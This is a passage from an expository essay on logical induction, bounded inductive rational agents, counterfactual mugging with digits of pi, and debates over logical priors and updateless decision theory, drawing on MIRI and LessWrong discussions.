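2. Try the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and look for a day after the deadline on which the price of S is still too low.

If S has a proof, the first search finds it, and the second never finds anything. If S has no proof, its price stays a fixed distance below $1 in the long run, so the second search finds a margin that the price fails to meet. One of the searches would always succeed, and which one did would show whether S has a proof. No procedure can decide this for every statement of arithmetic, so the rule can't exist.

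The criterion also allows mistakes on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on the 23rd day. The same is true of the first million days. The criterion therefore doesn't help the bettor who has ten seconds to price the ticket on the millionth digit, because it restricts only infinite sequences of prices.

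A logical inductor also makes no decisions, even about which computations to run. It can't give priority to the Goldbach conjecture when someone needs an answer soon. Russell and Wefald's program, by contrast, chooses which computations are worth the time they take. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that such a program might use a logical inductor to judge which mathematical facts are related, but they describe this as speculation. They don't intend their algorithm for practical use, and they describe its running time as abysmal.

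### A prover that settles bets wrongly

A deductive process is a growing list of statements. Its definition doesn't require them to be true, and Garrabrant and colleagues' existence theorem holds for every deductive process. We can therefore work out from their definitions what happens when the prover outputs false statements.

Suppose the prover reports the parity of every remote digit of pi incorrectly and leaves out any theorem that would contradict these reports. The trillionth digit is odd, but on day 10 the prover lists "the trillionth digit is even". From then on, "even" is true in every plausible world. A trader that buys "even" at $0.50 gains $0.50 on each ticket, so the price of "even" must rise towards $1. Another trader may use an excellent shortcut for computing digits and buy tickets on "odd", but it loses everything it pays for them. Once its losses reach its budget, the algorithm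 stops executing its orders, and its calculations no longer affect prices.

This market still satisfies the criterion. Its prices converge, and in the limit they obey the probability axioms. They are just wrong about pi.

The criterion still works when the prover is consistently wrong about parity, but a single isolated mistake can let any market meet it. Suppose the prover is honest except that it once lists "391 is prime", and on day 20 it also lists "391 is not prime". It can't take back the mistake, because each list must contain the one before. No world can mark both statements as true, so from day 20 on there are no plausible worlds. The set of values in the definition of exploitation then contains only values from the first 19 days. Since a trader holds finitely many kinds of ticket on each of those days, this set is finite and has an upper limit. So no trader exploits the market,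 whatever the prices are. The market could charge $0.70 for A and $0.40 for B forever and still meet the criterion.

These two cases make it hard to find anything in the model that values correctness. Traders that reason well tend to make money and can then place larger bets, but a trader's wealth measures how well it predicted the prover. The traders include every sufficiently fast program, even some that buy at random, and the algorithm gives more influence to those that have done well. When the prover is faulty, the algorithm therefore favours traders that copy the prover's mistakes.

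The prover comes closer to a standard of correctness, but the market can't check or replace it. The market is in the same position as the gambler whose bookmaker settles bets by a misprinted table. The people who chose the prover could value correctness, if they chose it because they wanted the truth about arithmetic, but that value would be theirs rather than the market's.

An observer might still describe the whole market as wanting not to be exploited, and that description fits its behaviour equally well whether the prover reports every parity correctly or reverses them all. The description therefore attributes to the market a desire to agree with the prover, which leads to correct logic only if the prover is correct.

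Some logic is built into the model. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" determine which worlds are plausible, and so how much a trader's tickets are worth. These rules resemble constitutive norms, since a market whose bookkeeping didn't follow them would not be a logical inductor. But the posted prices may still violate them on any given day. An agent with any goals could use those prices, whether it values stamps or number theory.

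### Learning from rewards

A market of this kind supplies an agent's beliefs, but the agent must still decide how to act on them. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, model choices directly. In each round, their agent chooses one option from a finite set and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but does not learn what reward the other options would have given. It is supposed to learn which option gives the highest reward in the present round, regardless of the effect on later ones.

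In each round, the agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get. It has access to a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in every round and promise a reward for choosing it. The list could contain, for example, every program that runs within a certain time limit.

In round *t*, *r*ₜ is the reward, *e*ₜ is the agent's estimate and *h*ₜ is the reward that some hypothesis promises. The theory has two requirements.

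The agent must not overestimate in the long run. Its average overestimation, which is the sum of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ over the first T rounds divided by T, must have a limit of at most zero as T grows, although it may be positive after any finite number of rounds.

The agent must also cover every hypothesis on the list. It rejects a hypothesis in every round where *h*ₜ is greater than *e*ₜ, meaning that the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects. If the agent rejects a hypothesis only finitely often, nothing more is necessary. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, it must have evidence against it. The agent gets this evidence by choosing certain rounds as tests and following the hypothesis's recommendation in them. The hypothesis's record is the sum of *r*ₜ − *h*ₜ over the tests so far, and this record must go to minus infinity along the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

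An agent that meets both requirements is a boundedly rational inductive agent. Either requirement would be easy to meet alone, since an agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid having to reject any hypothesis by always estimating 1. To meet both, the agent must estimate at least as much as any reliable hypothesis promises, and then earn as much as it estimated.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with bets on pi. In round *t*, the agent chooses between a known sum *x*ₜ and a bet that pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing otherwise. Let *x*ₜ alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, and assume the agent can't predict the digits better than chance.

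One hypothesis always recommends taking the known sum and promises exactly that sum. The promise is always accurate, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least *x*ₜ.

Another hypothesis always recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record grows by about 0.01 per test and reaches about +100 after 10,000 tests. The agent can't make the hypothesis look bad by testing it only when the digit is 0, because it doesn't know when that is. So the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument applies to 0.499 and 0.4999, so the estimate must be at least 0.5 in the limit. If a hypothesis recommends the same bet but promises 0.9, its record falls by about 0.4 per test, so the agent can keep rejecting it.

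In the long run, the agent must therefore estimate about 0.5 when the known sum is 0.4, and 0.6 when it is 0.6. These estimates average 0.55, and because the agent must not overestimate, its earnings must average 0.55 too. Always betting earns only 0.5, and so does always taking the known sum. The agent can reach 0.55 only by betting on the digit in nearly all the rounds where the known sum is 0.4 and taking the known sum in nearly all the others.

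An agent need not lose much through these tests. If it tests a bad hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes only 20 tests in the first million rounds. But the theory guarantees good choices only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agent need not give a remote digit even odds when it first meets one. They also say that no theory can tell people at what odds to bet on the Goldbach conjecture.

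### Avoiding losses without knowing why

In rounds where some option guarantees a certain reward, a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to earn at least that much. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit. Suppose that in every round a bettor offers the agent a package of tickets that is certain to lose $0.30 because two statements are secretly equivalent. Declining gives a reward of 0.5, and accepting gives 0.2. The hypothesis "decline, and expect 0.5" is correct whenever the agent follows it, so the agent must learn to earn 0.5 on average, which requires declining almost every time.

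The bettor could base each package on a new theorem, and the agent would still learn to decline without needing to discover any of the equivalences. Unlike a logical inductor, which has to bring the prices of equivalent statements together, this agent can stop trading with people who keep taking its money.

The same method works for a decision that a logically omniscient agent can't handle. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and so would know that the other was better. A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this contradiction because it considers only the rewards it has actually received. Whenever it tests a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for choosing the second option, it chooses that option and therefore gets 0, so it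 learns to choose the first.

This theory has no counterpart to a theorem prover, and the agent's estimates are about rewards, not statements. But a hypothesis may contain a lot of logic. If some digits of pi are easy to compute, a hypothesis that computes them correctly can predict high rewards and achieve them, and the agent must then learn to earn as much. If the digits are too hard to compute, or if nobody offers bets on them, the agent has no incentive to reason about pi. If a misprinted table determines the rewards, a hypothesis that reproduces the misprints will do better than one that computes the true digits.

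So any value for correctness in this model has to be in the reward. A designer could add one by giving the agent a reward of 1 for each valid proof it writes. The designer would need a way to check the proofs, and the agent would learn to write whatever passed the check.

### Games between learning agents

Oesterheld and colleagues also let two such agents play against each other. They prove a folk theorem, the game theorists' term for a result that describes a wide range of outcomes a game can settle into. Two boundedly rational inductive agents *can* converge to any individually rational correlated strategy profile. A correlated strategy profile is a pattern of joint choices in which one player's choices may vary with the other's. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure whatever the other did.

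In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting guarantees a player at least 0.3. Lasting cooperation gives both players more than that, so it is a possible outcome. Taking turns defecting alone is also possible, since it gives each player an average of 0.5.

Cooperation can last even though each agent considers only the present round, and defection earns a higher reward in any round whatever the other player does. Suppose an agent cooperates and estimates 0.7, and a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 0.9. The agent rejects this hypothesis in every ordinary round, so it has to test it repeatedly. If the other player cooperates during a test, the reward is 1 and the hypothesis's record rises by 0.1. If the other player defects too, the reward is 0.3 and the record falls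 by 0.6. For cooperation to last, the record must keep falling, so the other player must defect in more than one-seventh of the tests. For promises only slightly above 0.7, the threshold is about 43 percent.

This can happen if the agents tend to test defection in the same rounds. Each then finds that defection usually goes badly and returns to cooperating. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider their agents a promising model for superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike should cooperate even if they play only once. But the theorem also allows two agents that are rational by this theory's standard to learn to defect forever, in which case each gets 0.3, less than if both cooperated.

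### Whether a learning agent needs logic

Before he and his co-authors published this theory, Demski argued in an online exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, that a good theory of rational agents should give logic a distinct role. Kosoy doubted this. They disagreed about whether practising logic helps an agent get what it wants in a way that a general theory should describe. Neither claimed that an agent must value logic for its own sake.

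Demski began with prediction. Agents that predict what they will see have an advantage, because they can learn by watching before they have to act. An agent could in principle learn without predicting, by trying strategies and keeping the ones that earn rewards. Predicting and earning rewards are different tasks, but practice at one seems to improve the other.

He thought logic might be useful in the same way. An agent that makes up mathematical puzzles and solves them can get plenty of feedback on its ways of thinking before it faces a real problem. A person who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by working through imaginary positions. After that, progress depends more on time to think than on the number of games played.

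Kosoy preferred to start with what an agent should achieve. Her usual standard is regret, the difference between what an agent earns and what it would have earned with the best available strategy. Prediction is useful by this standard because the learning methods for which she could prove limits on regret use models of the environment. She knew of no comparable result for logic but said she would be interested to see one. She didn't rule out agents that make up puzzles, but she wanted someone to state exactly what they gain by doing so.

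She also proposed a way to get the benefits of practice without formal logic, by giving a learning agent a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose some part of the world behaves like a short program that takes an hour to run, and a much longer program always gives the same answers in a second. The agent can learn the short program from a few observations, but can't use it when it has to act within a minute. It would need a vast number of observations to discover the long program from the world alone. But in its free time it can run both programs on many inputs and learn that their answers match. It can then act quickly and well in situations it has seen only a few times, because it has learned a mathematical fact from experience with the computer, without proving it. Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details.

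Demski accepted that this captured part of what he meant, but he and Kosoy also wanted different things from a theory. People can say how plausible an unproved conjecture is, and he wanted to know what it means to do this well. Logical induction gave him an answer, even though its algorithm is far too slow to be how people do it. Kosoy said logical induction had encouraged her to study hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but she didn't think the logic was the important part.

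Boundedly rational inductive agents are some evidence for Kosoy's view, since they learn to bet sensibly on pi without assigning a probability to any statement. But they learn this over a long run of similar bets, whereas the chess player in Demski's example has to do well in the first real game. An agent that knows it will face a new kind of problem only once has a reason to practise beforehand, and problems with definite answers are good practice because the agent can find out whether it was right.

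An observer who saw such an agent regularly factoring numbers for no reward might wrongly conclude that it valued correct arithmetic for its own sake.

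## Caring about worlds that logic rules out

A boundedly rational inductive agent stops betting on "odd" once it learns that a digit of pi is even. But some decision theorists have argued that in certain bargains an agent should keep acting for the benefit of a world in which the digit is odd, even after proving that no such world exists. Their argument developed from an unusual view of probability and a puzzle about an ordinary coin.

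### Probability as a weight of concern

Scott Garrabrant, who later worked on logical induction, defended this view of probability on LessWrong in 2014 under the name Coscott. He believed that every mathematically possible universe exists and that none exists more than any other. If so, a probability can't measure how likely a universe is to be the real one. Garrabrant proposed that it measures how much an agent cares about what happens in that universe.

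He gave the example of an unfair coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. On his view, he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. This means that he would rather have a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, not that he hopes for heads. He would also choose $1 on heads over $8 on tails, but not over $10 on tails. Anyone who simply believed that heads was 90 percent likely would make the same choices, since Taylor's trade between probability and utility applies here too.

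The view seems to imply that nobody's probabilities can be wrong. Yet somebody who gives heads a probability of 50 percent because they don't know the coin is unfair seems mistaken, rather than different in what they care about. Garrabrant handled this case by dividing beliefs into terminal and instrumental, as philosophers divide values. An agent has a terminal belief in a statement if it gives more weight to worlds where the statement is true and has no further reason for doing so. It has an instrumental belief if it believes the statement because it thinks another of its beliefs implies it.

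The 50 percent is an instrumental belief that rests on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which leads people to expect a new coin to behave like the coins they have seen. But this person has overlooked that Garrabrant chose the coin for a thought experiment, so the conclusion doesn't follow and the belief is wrong. If the person holds Occam's razor as a terminal belief, then on Garrabrant's view the razor can't be wrong.

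Logic has a special place in the theory because it determines which instrumental beliefs are mistakes. A bettor who thinks that 391 is prime is wrong by his own standards if he accepts the axioms of arithmetic. His reason to correct the mistake is instrumental, since the mistake makes him spend money on worlds he wouldn't otherwise favour.

Some commenters thought the view confused probabilities with values, which people need to keep apart. For example, a student who has a 60 percent chance of passing a test, or 80 percent if he studies, needs those numbers to decide whether to study, and they are not facts about what he wants. On Garrabrant's view, however, the student would use the same numbers and would also study. A harder case is someone who decides to care only about universes in which God exists. Garrabrant accepted that this person should act as if God exists and would not be objectively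 mistaken, provided that their idea of God is logically consistent.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, had earlier listed a similar view among several possible interpretations of probability. He told Garrabrant that he was still not sure the view was right.

Another commenter asked whether Garrabrant cared about worlds where the 10,000th digit of pi is 3 about as much as worlds where it is 7. If the digit is in fact 7, the worlds where it is 7 are exactly the worlds where 1 + 1 = 2. The commenter asked how he could give the same worlds a tenth of the weight under one description and all of it under the other.

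Garrabrant answered that uncertainty about logic keeps its ordinary probabilities, so a person who doesn't know the digit is ignorant of it. Only indexical uncertainty, about where one is among the universes that exist, becomes a matter of caring. He held this view only "for now", and would treat uncertainty about logic the same way if he came to believe that logically inconsistent universes also exist.

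### Paying Omega

A puzzle called counterfactual mugging raised doubts about this division. Demski and Garrabrant credit it to Vladimir Nesov, who published it in 2009. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails.

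Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just loses $100. An agent that decides again after seeing the coin will refuse, and if it could foresee this, it would want to commit in advance to paying. An updateless agent doesn't need that commitment. According to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, updateless decision theory (UDT) always maximizes expected utility using the probabilities the agent started with, whatever it has learned since.

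The same structure can arise without a being like Omega. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant consider equivalent, Alice receives a high or a low card, which she may show. She loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is her opponent's probability that the card is high. Showing a low card reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar half the time, or $0.50 on average. If she never shows her card, *p* stays at 1/2 and she loses $0.25 each time. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low cards too, even though hiding a low card costs her money in that hand.

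A variant of the problem replaces the coin with the millionth digit of pi and raises the stakes. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $1,000. If it is odd, Omega pays $1,000,000, provided that the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. Before computing the digit, the agent gives each parity a probability of 1/2.

| Policy | Digit even | Digit odd | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when Omega asks | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | $499,500 |
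| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent then computes that the digit is even. Its probability for "odd" falls to zero, and paying is now worth −$1,000. After an ordinary coin has landed tails, the agent can at least say that heads was possible, and on Garrabrant's view a universe with heads exists. With the digit, the million dollars goes to an agent in a world that arithmetic has always ruled out.

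### The argument for a fixed logical prior

Vladimir Slepnev argued in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) that the agent may have to pay anyway. He called the post very speculative and probably confused, but people still discuss its central argument. It uses smaller stakes, $100 against $10,000, and runs as follows:

1. A good decision theory should always do what it would have committed itself to doing in advance.
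2. Committing oneself in advance is like writing a successor, a program that will make the later decision.
3. Imagine a machine that has to write a program P. P will face counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, and the machine will keep the winnings. The machine can't compute the digit, but P will be able to.
4. The machine only has to decide one thing about P, which is whether P pays when Omega asks.
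5. That decision is equivalent to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit has one parity and loses $100 if it has the other.
6. A machine that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 accepts this bet, so it writes a program that pays, however obvious the digit will be to that program.

If the machine's later decisions are to agree with what it would have programmed, it must pay as well. Slepnev called this agreement between decisions reflective consistency. It seems to require an agent to start with a logical prior, a fixed set of weights on mathematical statements, and to keep using it even after computing which statements are true. He described such a prior as its creator's arbitrary "logical degrees of caring".

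In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen explains the same conflict in terms of goals. Before an agent learns a logical fact, it would trade gains in worlds where the fact is false against losses elsewhere, so it must care about those worlds. Once it learns the fact, it stops making such trades. The ignorant agent and the informed agent therefore have different goals, much like two different people, and the ignorant one has a reason to restrain the other.

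An agent can pay and still meet the standard of logical correctness. It can compute the digit correctly, be certain that it is even, and understand that the payment benefits nobody who could exist. It resembles the bettor who accepts the proof that 391 is 17 × 23 and buys the ticket anyway. If Slepnev is right, an agent can get logic right and still care about logically impossible worlds.

The argument applies only to facts that the machine doesn't know when it writes the program. Nobody who already knows that 2 + 2 = 4 would write a successor that gives money away on the chance that the sum is 5. Benson-Tilsen allows a logical prior to contain some facts from the outset, because only facts learned later create a conflict. But slight initial uncertainty is enough to create one. With $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000, the policy of paying looks worthwhile to any agent that initially gives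 "odd" a probability above 1/1,001. An agent that was 99.8 percent sure of the right answer at the start would still have to pay after checking it.

The first step is the easiest to doubt. When a commenter asked whether doing what one would have committed to is always beneficial, another pointed out that it can't be, since some universe might punish agents for it. A defender of the principle admitted that some of the problem cases seem fairly believable, and compared them to Gödel's theorem, whose first examples were specially constructed and were followed by more natural ones. The defender still thought that the principle does much better than other strategies, even if nobody can prove it ideal.

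### Replies to the argument

One reply was that the offer makes no sense when the coin is logical. Suppose the digit is odd. To decide whether to hand over the million, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had checked it. But an agent that correctly checks an odd digit will find that it is odd. Omega could imagine that the agent's calculator broke and displayed "even", but then it would be working out what the agent does with a broken calculator, not what the agent would do if the digit were even. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises a similar difficulty about reasoning from a contradictory statement. It says it is not clear that it even means anything to ask exactly which laws of logic such a statement would violate, or how this would affect other statements.

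Slepnev agreed that this was a good point, since each parity looks equally impossible if the other is true. Another commenter's idea led him to propose that Omega compare proofs. If the digit is odd, classical logic can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because anything follows from a false assumption. But the proofs may differ greatly in length. If the agent is programmed to pay whenever Omega asks, a proof that it pays can be short, while a proof that it refuses requires computing a million digits of pi to reach a contradiction. Omega accepts the conclusion with the shorter proof.

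This rule has a strange consequence for easy digits. The third decimal digit of pi is 1, and the proof that it is odd takes one line. A proof that the agent refuses could then be the shorter one, and the agent would lose the prize through no fault of its own. A commenter suggested that this may be right, since a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If so, an agent never has to pay for the sake of a world in which 1 + 1 is 3.

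Nesov objected that a logical prior contains what he called a type error. An agent can care about physical universes and, by extension, abstract mathematical structures, but not about the statements that describe them, which are part of its map of the world. If the digit is even, "the digit is odd" describes no structure, so there is nothing for the agent to care about.

A longer comment in the same discussion makes a similar point. An updateless agent that sees a coin land learns where it is among a fixed collection of worlds, whereas by computing a digit it learns something about the collection itself, which changes how good each policy is. The commenter concluded that updateless decision theory wasn't made for this problem, and that the right answer here seemed to be not to pay. This distinction is close to Garrabrant's between indexical and logical uncertainty. It is a reason to treat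 coins and digits differently, but it doesn't show where Slepnev's argument goes wrong. The machine writing P still has to choose whether P pays, and it does so by betting on a digit, which Garrabrant and Nesov can both allow.

Defenders of the word "care" sometimes mean less by it than Nesov supposed. One proposed that people care about a hypothetical situation if they would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to stop their loved ones from dying in it. Most people would pay a penny for the case in which some remote digit of pi is even and another for the case in which it is odd, though they know one of these cases is impossible. Anyone who bets on a digit of pi therefore cares about impossible worlds in this sense.

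That usage is harmless, but it supports only the earlier steps of the argument. People stop offering the second penny once they have computed the digit. The argument for a fixed logical prior also needs the claim that they should act as if they were still willing to pay it, and a definition of "care" can't establish that.

How Omega chose the digit also matters. If it picked the digit's position at random, a policy of paying earns about $499,500 on average, even for an agent that knows every digit of pi, because about half of the positions hold an odd digit. The agent that has to pay then helps versions of itself that met Omega at other positions, and those versions are logically possible. People who feel that paying is obviously right may be imagining this case. Slepnev's argument doesn't depend on a random choice, because the machine is uncertain about one particular digit.

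### Paperclips and staples

Slepnev based his problem on one in Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An agent that wants only paperclips wakes up, and Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so Omega has made a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples and has given the agent control of it. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and Omega would have given control to an agent that wants only staples. The paperclip agent checks the digit and confirms that it is odd.

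The staple agent then asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, they would both have agreed that whoever won should hand the universe to the other.

keep control after winning: 1/2 × 10^10 = 5 × 10^9 paperclips

hand control over after winning: 1/2 × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19 paperclips

The deal looked ten billion times better to the paperclip agent, and the staple agent can make the same calculation about staples. But the digit is odd, so the paperclip agent would give up everything it has for paperclips in an impossible world.

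Wei Dai asked how far this reasoning goes. Should the agent also honour deals it would have made if it hadn't known the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2? And if it should keep control now, would it have been wrong to agree to the exchange before it knew the digit?

His practical example was two people building an AI together who want different things from it. They could decide now how much weight to give each person's goals, but they don't yet know how powerful the system will be or how efficiently it will serve each goal. Or they could let the AI set the weights later, when it has more information. By then, one of them may have little to bargain with and wish they had agreed on the weights earlier.

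A commenter argued that the winner should keep the universe, since both agents can compute the digit and so know it is odd, and the loser has nothing to offer. The other participant replied that a paperclip agent that couldn't yet compute the digit, and had a chance to rewrite itself, would surely make itself hand over control. The commenter wavered, then admitted to not knowing how to decide such cases. The other participant was about as unsure.

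The commenter was especially troubled that learning the digit seems to make the agent worse off whatever the digit is. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent's learning doesn't affect what anyone else does. Here, each agent would hand over control only while it didn't know whether it had won. Once both know, the expected number of paperclips falls from 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^9. If both agents foresaw this, they would give up a great deal to avoid learning the digit.

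The deal also depends on what the staple agent would have done if it had won. Several commenters would hand over control only to an agent they knew reasoned as they did, since otherwise there is no trade. This is harder to establish than in an ordinary exchange, because nobody can observe how the staple agent behaves in a world where the digit is even. The paperclip agent would have to infer that behavior from the staple agent's program, which is the same problem Omega had with the logical coin.

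### Attempts to define a logical prior

Slepnev presented the mugging problem at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in September 2013. He, Paul Christiano and others tried to define a logical prior precisely. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, they wanted an agent that would pay Omega when the mugging depended on a digit of pi, but would still compute the digit if somebody offered it an ordinary bet on it. They thought the prior might be a set of weights on mathematical theories, including some that were inconsistent in ways the agent's creators hadn't discovered.

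The workshop participants started from a method that Christiano and Benja Fallenstein had devised for consistent theories. It goes through every possible axiom in turn. If the theory built so far proves or refutes an axiom, the method does nothing. Otherwise it tosses a coin and adds either the axiom or its negation. To include inconsistent theories, the participants changed the test to reject a theory only if it had a *short* proof of a contradiction.

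With this change, the method can get stuck. Suppose a theory is inconsistent, but every proof of this is slightly too long to count. If adding an axiom A shortens one of these proofs enough to count, and adding "not A" does the same for another, the method can add neither. The group considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but gave up on the idea because they could not guarantee that the probability of each statement would settle instead of oscillating forever.

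They next tried to grade theories, defining a theory's quality as the probability that it meets a randomly chosen consistency requirement, such as "don't contain both this statement and its negation". A statement's quality is that of the best theory containing it. Then "if A were true, B would be true" holds when "A and B" has the same quality as A alone, which roughly means that the most consistent theory containing A also contains B.

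This definition gives contradictory answers about undecidable sentences. If the Peano axioms are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute the statement that they are consistent. Adding either that statement or its negation therefore gives a consistent theory, and consistent theories have the highest possible quality. So by the definition, if the Peano axioms were true, they would be both consistent and inconsistent. Omega needs a single answer about what the agent would do, so it can't rely on a definition like this.

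The attempt that Slepnev counted as successful again used the length of proofs. It generates random proofs in a theory, giving shorter ones more weight by making them more likely, and discards the invalid ones. It then considers only proofs of statements like "if the agent does X, it gets Y". The probability that X leads to Y is the total weight of the proofs that X leads to Y, divided by the total weight of the proofs that X leads to any payoff. For example, if proofs that paying leads to $1,000,000 have a total weight of 0.009, and proofs that it leads to nothing have a total weight of 0.001, the agent assigns a 90 percent probability to getting $1,000,000 if it pays.

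These shares add up to 1 even if the agent never does X, and even if the theory is inconsistent. The agent can therefore combine several theories, such as the Peano axioms plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and the same axioms plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd", and weight its calculations accordingly.

The remaining fault was that an agent that gives the two theories equal weight buys the original $4 ticket on the digit being even, which it values at $1, without computing the digit. Slepnev corrected this with Wei Dai's idea of having the agent choose which program to run rather than which act to perform.

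| Program | Value for the $4 ticket | Value in the mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without computing | $1 | $499,500 |
| Compute, then accept only if it pays | $3 | $0 |

With the ticket, the agent does better by computing the digit and buying only if it is even, which earns $6 half the time. In the mugging, a program that computes the digit refuses whenever Omega asks, so it never earns the million. The agent uses correct arithmetic only where its prior implies that this will help.

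Slepnev's method still needs "a suitable prior", which has remained difficult to choose. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), Demski proposed a different prior that he hoped would work well with updateless choice. Benson-Tilsen later listed the requirements for such a prior. Computing it more exactly must not bring in new logical facts, since that would recreate the conflict between the ignorant agent and the informed one. The prior must also represent the consequences of each policy and allow the agent to benefit from computations it performs later. These requirements are in tension because working out a policy's consequences requires logical reasoning.

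A logical inductor doesn't meet these conditions, because its traders compute digits of pi without reporting that they have done so. Once their trades have settled the price of a digit, we can't query the inductor for what it would have believed if the computation had come out differently. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests letting the inductor choose a policy early, while it is still uncertain enough to expect a benefit from paying. But an inductor's early prices can be arbitrary, so a policy chosen too early might rest on prices unrelated to mathematics.

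### Updateless choice against learning

More recent critics have focused on the danger of trusting an early opinion forever. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that updateless decision theory takes the demand for consistency over time so far that it conflicts with learning. A prior that doesn't reflect reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs, which an agent that updates might correct. The post opposes building a robot with a fixed logical prior, since it might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

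The post also observes that updateless theorists disagree about how far back an agent should go to find the opinions that bind it. Some would go back to before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the world. An agent that goes back only to a time when it knew the basic facts could have made its commitments then. But according to the post, no agent can think through every possible commitment at once, so it must make some late. Demski and Garrabrant had noted the related limit that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation.

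As an alternative, the post proposes an agent that learns in the ordinary way and makes commitments as it goes, using everything it knows at the time. If this agent thinks of Omega's offer before computing the digit, it commits to paying and later pays. If it first hears of the offer after finding that the digit is even, it refuses. An updateless agent that started without knowing the digit pays in both cases. The post acknowledges that an agent free to rewrite itself from the moment of its creation could also lock in bad commitments this way.

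Demski, who is more sympathetic to updateless choice, raised a similar worry in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose that Omega comes back every week and asks for $100 because of the same digit of pi. If the digit had been different, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week instead. An agent with a fixed prior makes the same choice each time, so after ten years it has paid about $52,000 for the sake of a world it has known all along to be impossible. Demski expected many people who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth. Some commenters saw nothing wrong with paying every time. Another would always pay if the request depended on a coin toss, but never if it depended on a digit of pi.

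Demski thought his Lizard World case was more persuasive. An updateless agent starts out 50 percent sure that it will live on Earth and 50 percent sure that it will live among lizards, who reward agents for not being updateless. If Omega's offer on Earth is worth $4,950 and the lizards pay, say, $20,000 to agents whose policy is to refuse it, refusing looks better because the two worlds are equally likely and the lizards pay more. The agent will keep refusing even after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard. A commenter objected that other imaginary creatures might reward the opposite policy and cancel out the lizards' reward. Demski granted that he had overstated how often such cases would prevent learning, but he didn't expect all the rewards to cancel out.

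Demski therefore considered a compromise in which the agent always uses an updateless policy based on what it knew at some earlier date, and that date gets later without limit. The agent would pay Omega for a while and eventually stop. He didn't claim that rationality requires this. One commenter replied that in any single case an agent must either learn from a fact or keep its earlier bargain, and that no formula avoids this choice. Another proposed that the agent keep its prior about physics but learn freely about logic, which is close to Garrabrant's 2014 position.

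*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns the compromise into a definite rule. It treats the hypotheses in the agent's prior as parties to a bargain. If there is no agreement, the agent learns from what it sees. Otherwise it chooses the policy with the largest product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. With the logical coin, paying costs $1,000 under the hypothesis "even" and brings nothing in return, so there is no agreement. If a second offer reverses the parities, an agent that accepts both offers gains $999,000 whether the digit is even or odd, so there is an agreement. The agent will therefore pay to benefit an impossible world, but only as part of a package that leaves it better off in the actual one.

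Demski acknowledges that the rule still has a flaw. If every policy that does better under one hypothesis does worse under another, the product can never be positive, and the rule no longer prefers policies that do better under all the other hypotheses.

The claim that updateless agents are stable also remains partly unproven. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that an agent using updateless decision theory would choose successors that use it too. He and two co-authors sketched some basic results of this kind in 2025, in *Understanding Trust*. He expects any such result to need assumptions, such as that other agents respond only to an agent's policy, not to how the agent arrived at it. A critic thought this assumption unlikely to hold in practice, because a programmer's decision about what a machine should do resembles other people's decisions, while the machine's own decision a thousand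 years later may resemble those of other machines.

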